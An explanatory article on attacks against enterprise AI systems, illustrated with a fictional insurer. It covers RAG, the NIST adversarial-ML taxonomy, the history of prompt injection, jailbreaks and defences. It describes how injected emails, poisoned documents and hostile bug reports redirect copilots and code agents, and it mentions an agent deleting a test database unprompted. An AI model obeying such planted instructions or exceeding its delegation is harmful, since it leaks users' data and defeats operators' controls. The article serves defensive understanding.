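# Attacks on enterprise AI systems: prompt injection, poisoning, evasion and extraction, and the defences against them

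## How copilots, document search and code agents work

Attacks on enterprise AI systems are attempts to make a company's AI software leak information, give wrong answers or take actions the company never authorised. An AI system's behaviour comes largely from a model fitted to many examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and someone who controls part of the text or data around that model can often change what the system does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses its title as the name for the study of such attacks and leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity.

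Attackers plant instructions in text that an assistant reads (prompt injection), tamper with the data behind a system (poisoning), disguise an input so that a filter mislabels it (evasion), or reconstruct a model or its secrets from its answers (extraction). How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on who can write to the system's inputs and what the system can access.

Wexcombe Mutual, a fictional home and car insurer, uses four AI systems. Its claims handlers have a copilot, an assistant built into their office software. Customers and call-centre staff use a search system that answers questions from Wexcombe's policy documents. The company's programmers work with a code agent, which reads, writes and runs software. A fraud classifier scores every incoming claim. All except the classifier run on a large language model.

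### The model and its context

A large language model (LLM) continues text, and people can direct it with instructions in plain language. It processes text as tokens, which are word fragments stored as numbers. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, outputs one more, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the response is complete.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections, also called parameters) whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and with rewards for good responses. Wexcombe pays for access to a finished model, or downloads one whose developer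 has published the weights, and builds its own software around it without doing any training itself. The report likewise distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components.

The finished model contains nothing about Wexcombe's customers or this morning's mail, so that information has to be supplied as text in the context. The context is everything an LLM receives for one response: the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of any tools. It also has to include the conversation so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's code agent, resends the earlier messages with each new one. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for the input and response combined in one call.

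At the start of the context stands the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for the application. Suppose a customer asks Wexcombe's policy search about a burst pipe. The assembled context might look like this:

| Part, in order | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Answer only from the supplied passages and name the source document | Wexcombe's developers |
| Earlier conversation | A question about flood cover, and the answer to it | The customer and the model |
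| Retrieved passage | The home policy's clause on water escaping from pipes | Wexcombe's product team |
| Retrieved passage | Advice on drying out a kitchen after a leak | An outside repair firm |
| New question | Does the policy pay for a burst pipe? | The customer |

Software usually labels the parts of the model's input. In the OpenAI interface that Bolin describes, each item has a role. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. But the labels and the text they mark reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that instructions and data have no separate channels.

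### Retrieval-augmented generation

The two passages in the middle of the table come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design under that name. Its system searched Wikipedia and passed the results to a text generator with 400 million parameters. On one standard set of questions, it gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best 11-billion-parameter model that answered without searching documents. The paper also showed that swapping the document index updates the system's knowledge without retraining. Companies value RAG for this reason, but it also means that anyone who can edit the store can change the answers.

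The process has five steps, and the first two happen before anyone asks a question.

1. Software splits each document into passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, is 800 tokens with an overlap of 400 between neighbours, so most sentences in a long file land in two chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together. The two models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default.
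3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector of the same length.
4. The system compares the question's vector with those of the chunks and picks the *k* closest. OpenAI's search returns up to 10 chunks unless the developer asks for more.
5. The application copies those chunks into the context, and the LLM writes its answer. Lewis and colleagues simply joined the retrieved text to the question.

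The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question *q* and a document passage *d*,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products; the bottom divides out their lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they stand at right angles. With invented vectors of three numbers, let the burst-pipe question be (3, 4, 0), which has length 5:

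| Passage | Vector | Length | *q · d* | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home policy, water from pipes | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Repair firm, drying out a kitchen | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 11 | 11 / 15 ≈ 0.73 |
| Travel policy, delayed flights | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 12 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |

With *k* = 2, the policy clause and the repair firm's advice enter the context and the travel policy stays out. Without dividing by length, the travel policy would have scored 12 and displaced the kitchen passage, which would have scored 11. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 beforehand, so the product alone gives the right ranking.

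Semantic search can find relevant text that a search for matching words would miss. An OpenAI example compares three sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question, yet its cosine similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating moon cake has the largest word overlap, 40%, but a cosine similarity of 28%.

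Working systems add more stages. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the user's question, splits a complicated one into several searches, and runs keyword search alongside vector search. It then reranks the results and passes up to 20 chunks to the model. Some rerankers score the question and a passage together instead of comparing separate vectors for each. This is more precise, according to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026).

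The cosine formula does not take into account who wrote a passage or whether it is true, so the search ranks the repair firm's handbook and Wexcombe's own policy wording in the same way. A developer can narrow the search beforehand by attributes such as file name or date, but somebody has to record those attributes and set the filter.

A RAG system's answers can also draw on what the model learned in training. On the same test, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Readers therefore can't assume that every statement in a RAG answer came from the documents.

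### What a copilot adds

A copilot is an AI assistant built into office software that can read a user's mail, files and chats with that user's permissions. In Microsoft's description of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user first types a request in an application such as Word. Copilot then looks up relevant material in the organisation's data, which can include calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings, and adds it to the request. This step is called grounding. The LLM generates a response to the enlarged request, and Copilot returns it to the application. The search uses an organisation-wide index of text files, but users see only results they already have permission to open.

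This rule does protect confidential documents. If a claims handler at Wexcombe is not allowed to open the payroll folder, neither is the copilot working for that handler. But the rule governs who may read a document, and an attacker may care more about who wrote it. An email from a stranger sits in the handler's own mailbox, so the handler is allowed to read it and the copilot can bring it into the context, perhaps next to a confidential claims file.

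### What an agent adds

An agent is software that calls an LLM repeatedly and uses tools to carry out the actions specified in the model's output. A tool is a function that the program makes available to the model, such as searching the web or running a command. The model receives a description of each tool and outputs a request to use one, which the program then carries out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step.

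Bolin describes how Codex handles a developer's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code. Codex assembles a context from the system message, the tool definitions, several layers of instructions, a note of the current folder and the request itself. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. Codex runs the command, adds the call and the file's contents to the context, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

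Codex starts each new context with an exact copy of the old one. Text that the agent read in a file at its second step is therefore still there at its twentieth, where it can affect an action unrelated to that file. Codex replaces the context with a shorter version only when it grows too long.

Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which developers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Those servers must enforce their own limits, and they can change the list of tools they offer during a conversation.

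A product's name is a poor guide to what kind of system it is. Wexcombe's copilot drafts replies, and the handler sends them. If the company let it choose and carry out its own steps, including sending mail, it would be an agent, even if it were still called a copilot.

### Predictive classifiers

Most fraud, malware and spam filters belong to an older family that Vassilev and colleagues call predictive AI, to distinguish it from generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In 2025 they still counted predictive systems as the majority of industrial applications. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". An algorithm fits the model to correctly labelled examples during the training stage, and the model then labels new examples during the deployment stage.

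Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature of the input by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a number *z*, and converts *z* into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose Wexcombe's classifier used two features, the amount claimed in thousands of pounds and the number of earlier claims, and that training had produced *z* = −3 + 0.2 × amount + 1 × earlier claims. A £6,000 claim from someone with two earlier claims gives *z* = 0.2 and a fraud probability of 0.55. With one earlier claim, *z* falls to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31. If the company investigates every claim with a probability above 0.5, the decision boundary is the set of claims for which *z* is exactly zero. Claims with *z* above zero go to an investigator, and the rest go straight to payment. Real classifiers use far more features and have more complicated boundaries.

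This classifier does not follow instructions, so a sentence in the claim form ordering it to approve the claim is processed like any other text. An attacker has to change the claim enough to cross the classifier's decision boundary, or move the boundary by tampering with the training examples. The two families overlap in practice. Generative models can also classify, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system may include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. If a chatbot's filter is a classifier, attacks on classifiers can be used against the chatbot too.

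### Who can write to Wexcombe's systems, and what they can reach

| System | What enters it | Who can write there | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail copilot | A handler's requests, mail, chats, calendar and files | The handler, colleagues and anyone who knows the email address | Everything the handler may open; it shows answers and drafts, and the handler sends them |
| Policy search (RAG) | Questions; policy wordings, the claims manual and repair firms' handbooks | Customers and call-centre staff ask; the product team and approved repair firms upload documents | The document store only; it returns text |
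| Code agent | Requests, code, bug reports, open-source packages, web pages, tool descriptions and results | Wexcombe's programmers, customers and suppliers who report bugs, package authors, website owners, operators of tool servers | The code, a command line, the internet and whatever the programmer's credentials open, including a test copy of the claims database |
| Fraud classifier | Claim forms, photographs and repair invoices; for training, past claims with investigators' verdicts | Claimants and repair firms; investigators supply the verdicts | No tools, but its score decides which claims Wexcombe pays without human review |

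An approved repair firm appears in some form in every row. It can put text or data into all four systems through its normal work, without stealing a password. It emails the claims handlers, uploads its handbook to the document store, reports bugs in the supplier website and submits the invoices that the classifier scores.

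## How the NIST taxonomy classifies the attacks

A dishonest repair firm would need different kinds of access to attack each of Wexcombe's systems, and a defence that protects one may not protect the others. The insurer, its suppliers and outside researchers need shared names for these attacks so that they can record and compare them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine learning and cybersecurity communities often use different terms, and one purpose of the NIST taxonomy is to standardise them.

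*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier draft of the NIST taxonomy. NIST replaced it in 2023 with the first draft of the present series. The latest final edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, came out in March 2025.

### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

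The taxonomy has separate parts for predictive and generative systems. It also classifies attacks by stage, which is either training or deployment. For a generative model, training includes fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. The stage depends on when the attacker interferes, so tampering with training data is a training-stage attack even if the model first misbehaves a year later.

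Attackers of either type of system may have three goals, and generative AI adds a fourth:

- **Availability breakdown** means stopping other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system.
- **Integrity violation** means making the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, such as a false summary or a low fraud score.
- **Privacy compromise** means getting at restricted information, which may be training data, documents that the application can read, or the model's own weights.
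- **Misuse enablement**, the extra goal for generative AI, means getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The NIST taxonomy uses "privacy" in a broader sense than ordinary speech. Security specialists would usually call this category "confidentiality", and it includes the theft of a model even when no personal data leaves the company.

An attacker's capabilities are the parts of the system that the attacker can control or use. There are four for generative AI:

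| Capability | What the attacker can do | Who might have it at Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change training examples | Owners of websites from which the LLM's developer collected text |
| Query access | Send requests and read the responses | Customers using the policy search |
| Resource control | Change documents, web pages or other material that the system reads while running | Approved repair firms, and anyone who can email a claims handler |
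| Model control | Change the model's parameters | The supplier of a model that Wexcombe downloads |

The list for predictive AI has six entries. Training data control, query access and model control appear again. Testing data control is the power to alter the inputs a finished model will label, and source code control is the power to change the learning algorithm or the software libraries it uses. The sixth entry, label limit, is a restriction on the attacker, who can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.

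The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers study the white-box case to find out how a system would fare against the worst possible adversary. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defences and adjusts to them. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to query it. Vassilev and colleagues regard these attacks as the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere between the two.

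If Wexcombe builds its policy search on a model with published weights, an attacker can download and study the same model. The attacker still doesn't know the system prompt or what is in the document store, so this is a gray-box case. Attackers can also learn about a model by querying it, which is called model extraction. This is often a step towards a stronger attack that depends on what they have learned.

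### Where each attack belongs

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives attacks identifiers made up of "NISTAML" and a number. Vassilev (2025), the lead author, explains in the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that the index lets people refer to attacks and defences precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Goal | Capability | Stage | NISTAML |
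|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | As the system's user, types instructions that override the developer's | Any of the four | Query access | Deployment | .018 |
| Jailbreak | As the system's user, gets a model to produce forbidden output | Misuse | Query access | Deployment | .018 (no entry of its own) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Places instructions in material that the system later reads | Availability, integrity, privacy | Resource control | Deployment | .015 |
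| Retrieval poisoning | Plants documents in a store that a RAG system searches | Integrity | Resource control | Deployment | No entry of its own; discussed under .015 |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data | Availability; for generative AI, also integrity | Training data control | Training | .013 |
| Backdoor poisoning | Trains in hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off | Integrity; for generative AI, also privacy | Training data control; for predictive AI, also testing data control | Training, with the trigger at deployment | .023 |
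| Model poisoning | Tampers with a model's parameters | Availability, integrity | Model control | Training | .011, .026, .051 |
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a classifier mislabels it | Integrity | Testing data control, or query access in the black-box form | Deployment | .022; black-box form .025 |
| Model extraction | Learns about a model by querying it | Privacy | Query access | Deployment | .031 |
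| Data extraction | Gets a model to reveal training data or confidential context | Privacy | Query access | Deployment | .038 |
| Prompt extraction | Gets a model to reveal its system prompt | Privacy | Query access | Deployment | .035 |

The first two digits of an attack's number show its main heading in the index: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply chain attacks. The first four are attackers' goals, while the supply chain is a route into a system. The number is not a reliable guide to an attacker's goal. Prompt injection has an availability number, .018, but the index lists it under all four goals. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain.

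The index also omits two identifiers for availability attacks through indirect injection, .016 and .017, which appear in the body of the taxonomy. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on the index's first page, in a note on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, and left the correction to a future revision. Anyone who logs attacks by number would do well to record the name too.

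### Two attacks on Wexcombe

Suppose a repair firm sends a claims handler an email containing an instruction for the copilot. The handler asks the copilot to draft a reply. The draft includes details from another customer's claim, and the handler sends it without reading it closely.

The second attack targets the fraud classifier. A claimant with two earlier claims wants to submit a false claim for £6,000. Under the formula given earlier, that claim has a fraud probability of 0.55 and would go to an investigator. The claimant asks for £4,900 instead. This gives *z* = −3 + 0.98 + 2 = −0.02 and a fraud probability of about 0.495, so Wexcombe pays without an investigation.

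| Dimension | Email to the copilot | Reduced false claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Generative | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Privacy compromise | Integrity violation |
| Capability | Resource control, through the handler's mailbox | Testing data control, through the claim form |
| Knowledge | Black-box | Black-box, if the claimant knows only which earlier claims led to an investigation |
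| NISTAML | .015, indirect prompt injection | .025, black-box evasion |

The email attack also violates integrity, because the copilot did something the handler never requested. Vassilev and colleagues describe some attacks of this kind as combining the two goals. Their taxonomy also has a narrower entry, .039, for cases where an injected instruction makes a system leak information from connected resources.

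The same document can fall under a different entry in the index if the attacker's plan changes. If a repair firm submitted a series of invoices this year to distort what next year's classifier learns, it would be poisoning the training data. Investigators would still decide which claims to label as fraud, so the firm would face a label limit, and NIST would call the attack clean-label poisoning (.012). Each invoice might look the same as one meant for evasion, but checking today's scores would not be enough to stop the attack. Wexcombe would also have to examine the claims it uses for training.

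### Attacks that fit the categories badly

Despite its name, retrieval poisoning is not data poisoning under the definitions Vassilev and colleagues use. They call it "knowledge base poisoning" and discuss it in their section on indirect prompt injection. Data poisoning requires control of training data, and a RAG system's document store is not training data. The model reads the documents at deployment, and the attacker needs resource control, just as they would to hide an instruction in an email.

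A planted document need not contain an instruction. A repair firm's handbook could falsely state that Wexcombe covers gradual leaks, and the policy search could repeat this to customers. NIST's glossary defines prompt injection as exploiting the way an application joins untrusted input to a trusted party's prompt, which is broad enough to include a false statement. In the more common sense, a prompt injection contains an instruction to the model. "Retrieval poisoning" is useful as a separate name because a filter that checks for instructions could let the false handbook through.

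Evasion has the opposite problem, since the index lists it only for predictive AI. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues named evasion among the predictive attacks that also apply to generative AI, but the corresponding sentence in the 2025 edition omits it. NIST's announcement of the 2025 edition still lists evasion as an attack on generative systems. The distinction matters for chatbots with filters. A customer who disguises a harmful question to get it past a classifier is evading a predictive model, but if the filter is an LLM, the same disguise could fall under evasion or direct prompting. The sensible choice is to go by what the component does, which makes this evasion because the filter is there to classify.

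The 2025 edition discusses model extraction for generative AI and shows it in the diagram of attacks on generative systems, but the generative part of the index has no entry for it. The predictive identifier, .031, is the natural one to use. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, is also in the diagram but has no identifier. The only entry under misuse in the index is prompt injection.

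The 2025 edition gives agents less than a page and no identifier. Vassilev and colleagues treat agent hijacking mainly as a possible result of prompt injection, with worse consequences because the agent has tools. Wexcombe could therefore use .015 to classify a malicious bug report that misdirects its code agent. That label identifies how the instruction got in, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer on a screen from a command that the agent runs with a programmer's credentials.

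### What changed from the 2023 edition

NIST issued the 2023 edition in January 2024. For the next edition, NIST said it added the index and mainly updated and restructured the section on generative AI.

The earlier edition called the fourth goal "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives. The 2025 edition calls it "misuse enablement" and defines it as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions. Writing propaganda with an unrestricted model could count as abuse under the old definition, but it doesn't meet the new one because there is no restriction to circumvent. A security team can check whether someone circumvented a restriction, but the new definition leaves out some harmful uses of AI.

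The 2025 edition also replaced source code control with model control in its list of capabilities for generative AI. Source code control had included wrapping a harmless model in malicious code. The edition dropped a section on model files that run hidden code when loaded. This fits the decision to leave conventional software flaws to other taxonomies, but Vassilev still warned about the danger of such files in his 2025 slides. New sections cover agents and benchmarks for measuring vulnerability.

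### What NIST says about defences

Vassilev and colleagues list possible mitigations for each main class of attack but express considerable doubt about them. Cryptographers can prove that certain methods are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Companies therefore adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

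Some theoretical results suggest that better engineering alone cannot remove certain weaknesses. According to one that Vassilev and colleagues cite, if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it would then leave the model open to attack, though an attacker might not find such a prompt easily. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before deployment, since it can close off many routes of attack and make the rest require more resources than an attacker is able or willing to spend. They advise organisations that trust models with high-stakes work to consider other measures as well.

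NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof of its own that extends the logic behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented the proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

Defences are also hard to evaluate. Studies often use different assumptions and methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and researchers may test a defence only against attacks they already know. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but this takes time. Many defences look strong at first and then fail against an unforeseen attack. Even a careful evaluation describes a model at one moment, and can underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck would achieve.

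Defences also have drawbacks, such as blocking honest requests. Suppose filter A stops 90% of attacks but blocks 5% of honest requests, while filter B stops 80% and blocks 1%. The choice between them depends on what the company values. A filter that stopped 80% of attacks and blocked 5% of honest requests would be worse than either, because A stops more attacks while blocking the same share of honest requests, and B stops as many attacks while blocking fewer honest requests. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on several measures at once for this reason. A company that compared only the share of attacks stopped would prefer filter A and overlook the honest requests it blocks.

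The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and creates no legal requirement or legal defence. It does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, and its scope excludes how organisations should decide whether to build or use an AI system in light of the attacks. Wexcombe can use the document to name an attack and look up possible defences, but it contains no set of controls to implement.

### NIST's work on controls and agents since 2025

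NIST is developing such controls in a separate project based on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy measures for information systems. An overlay is a set of measures selected from the catalogue and adapted for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, for LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Wexcombe's copilot and policy search would fall under the overlay for LLM assistants, its fraud classifier under the one for predictive AI, and its code agent under the one for single agents. The 2025 taxonomy is one of the project's sources. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. In October 2026, it still said it "will develop" the series.

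"Super intelligence" in the project's title means artificial intelligence of any kind, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". NIST's "predictive SI" therefore includes ordinary fraud classifiers.

NIST has focused much of its attention in 2026 on agents. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked for information on how to secure them, and named hijacking and backdoors among the risks. The centre went on to lead a standards programme for agents that covers security, identity and interoperability, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on identity, authentication and authorisation,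 which concern how a system establishes which agent is acting and what it may do.

Agents can also cause damage when nobody has attacked them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An example would be Wexcombe's code agent deleting the test database against company policy without anyone directing it to. If a planted bug report had caused the deletion, it would be an attack. Investigators may not know which occurred until they have examined everything the agent read. The document's ten voluntary practices, which include collecting and retaining evidence, are mainly for organisations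 that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a public draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments due by December 18. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, with a separate index for those attacks. This could fill the largest gap in the 2025 edition. Until NIST finalises the draft, the 2025 identifiers are safer to cite.

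### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Security teams also use two other references for different purposes. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes short lists for developers of the most important risks to applications, including those that use LLMs. These lists are most useful for deciding what to check first. Vassilev reported in 2025 that NIST was collaborating with OWASP's generative AI project on agent security.

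MITRE ATLAS, published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of case studies and of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It helps defenders describe an attack as a sequence of steps. Vassilev and colleagues cite one of its case studies, about the threat intelligence service VirusTotal. Attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the service to misclassify that family. In NIST's terms, the attackers used control of training data to violate the system's integrity.

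## What prompt injection is and whether it can be eliminated

Prompt injection means getting an LLM application to follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. The repair firm's email to Wexcombe's copilot is an example. The firm only had to write something where an LLM would read it, without finding a bug in the program, so the way the models work keeps limiting attempts to remove the flaw.

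### The reports of 2022

*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits the first report of prompt injection to Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company. Cefalu told OpenAI about the flaw in GPT-3, then its leading LLM, on May 3, 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the flaw private until September 22.

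By then the flaw was public. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did the same even when Goodside warned in his request that the passage might contain a trick.

Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases, because in both cases a program joins its own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. Three days later, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. Such pranks did limited damage because, as Preamble recalled in *5 Years of Defending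 AI*, the models of 2022 had no connection to outside systems, whereas copilots and agents do.

### Who writes the text and who suffers

| Attack | Who writes the text | What it gets round | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The system's user | The developer's instructions for this application | The company that runs it, or its other customers |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user's request, the developer's instructions or both | The user, and anyone whose data the user can open |
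| Jailbreak | The system's user | Restrictions on what the model may output | People whom the forbidden output helps to harm |

Wexcombe's policy search can only return text from its document store, so a customer who injects instructions gains little beyond an odd answer. Suppose the company extended the search so that customers could also ask about the status of their claims. A tool would fetch claim records, and the system prompt would include an instruction to discuss only the logged-in customer's claims.

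The harm a hostile customer could do depends on how the programmers built the tool. If it accepts any customer number that the model outputs and can open every record, only one sentence in the system prompt protects other customers' claims. A customer who got the model to disregard that sentence could read those claims, and could perhaps alter them if the tool also writes to the database. Vassilev and colleagues warn that direct prompting can even lead an application to run an attacker's own database queries. Sometimes a user may only have to ask for database rows that the system was supposed to summarise.

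The programmers could instead have the tool take the customer number from the login session, which the model's output cannot change. A customer might still get the model to ignore its system prompt, but the tool would return only that customer's own records.

### The difference from jailbreaking

Willison complained in March 2024 that people were saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection works by joining untrusted input to the application developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. By this definition, an attack on an application that never joins trusted and untrusted text is not prompt injection.

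Other authorities classify jailbreaking differently. Vassilev and colleagues treat jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as kinds of "direct prompting attack", and the two can overlap. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to the vendor Pillar Security.

Willison's distinction is the more useful one for a company like Wexcombe. A customer who got its assistant to explain how to make a weapon would have defeated restrictions that the LLM's developer trained into the model. But the rule against showing customers a neighbour's claim exists only at Wexcombe, and the developer never trained the model to treat that claim as forbidden. Good scores on jailbreak tests are therefore little evidence that Wexcombe's records are safe.

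### Cases that strain the definitions

A claims handler pastes a paragraph from a repair firm's letter into the copilot and asks for a summary, without noticing that the paragraph contains an instruction to the model. This is indirect injection because the firm wrote the instruction and the handler is the victim, even though the text arrives in the user's own message, as it does in direct injection. The route still matters for defence, because software that gives users' messages more weight than retrieved documents will treat the hostile paragraph as if the handler had written it.

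Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, note that since September 2026 one version of Anthropic's Claude Code has marked the start and end of pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. They tested how well models manage without such marks, in an experiment with no attacker. Each of their 300 editing tasks contained some pasted text with a casual remark by the user typed below it. When only a line break separated the two, 20 models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. Adding a blank line did not significantly help any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the error in 19 of the 20, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 19% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 32% to 11.7%. These figures are not attack success rates, because the models mistook a user's words for data and an injection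 depends on the opposite mistake, but they do suggest that models are poor at finding unmarked boundaries.

A link can cause a similar problem if it opens an assistant with a request already typed in. When a stranger wrote the request and a handler clicks the link, the model again receives the text as the handler's own message. Authorship and harm again point to indirect injection, and a filter that checked only documents and web pages would miss it. The case is clearer if the software sends the request as soon as the page opens, because the handler hasn't authorised it. If the software waits, a handler who reads the request and presses Enter has in a sense authorised it, and the attack looks more like an ordinary confidence trick.

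The hardest case is a document whose legitimate purpose is to give instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses the example of an agent whose developer tells it to inspect a bug report and fix all relevant issues. Suppose a supplier's bug report asks Wexcombe's code agent to correct the date format on the claims page, and also to copy the test database to another server. The agent should correct the date format, even though an outsider wrote the request, but it should not copy the database, because the programmer delegated only the first kind of task. A filter that looked only for instructions in untrusted text would treat the two requests alike.

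That test works only when the user limits what they delegate. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI advises users to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." Such a request arguably authorises whatever the emails ask for, so even a careful human assistant would struggle to distinguish an injected instruction from authorised work.

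### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a Wexcombe program looks up claims by inserting the surname from a web form into the text of a query. This works for Patel but will probably fail for O'Brien, because SQL uses an apostrophe to end a piece of text and the database will read "Brien" as part of the command. In SQL injection, an attacker exploits the same flaw by entering text that the database will run as a command.

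Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the surname should go:

`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?`

The program supplies the surname separately from the command. The database executes only the command and treats the surname as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains.

In 2022, Willison hoped for an LLM interface that worked the same way, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, and that text in the input could still hijack it. By April 2023, Willison thought such an interface would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current LLM architecture.

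Vassilev and colleagues liken the underlying flaw in LLM applications to the one behind SQL injection, because both let an attacker deliver instructions through a data channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous. David C, its technical director for platforms research, set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

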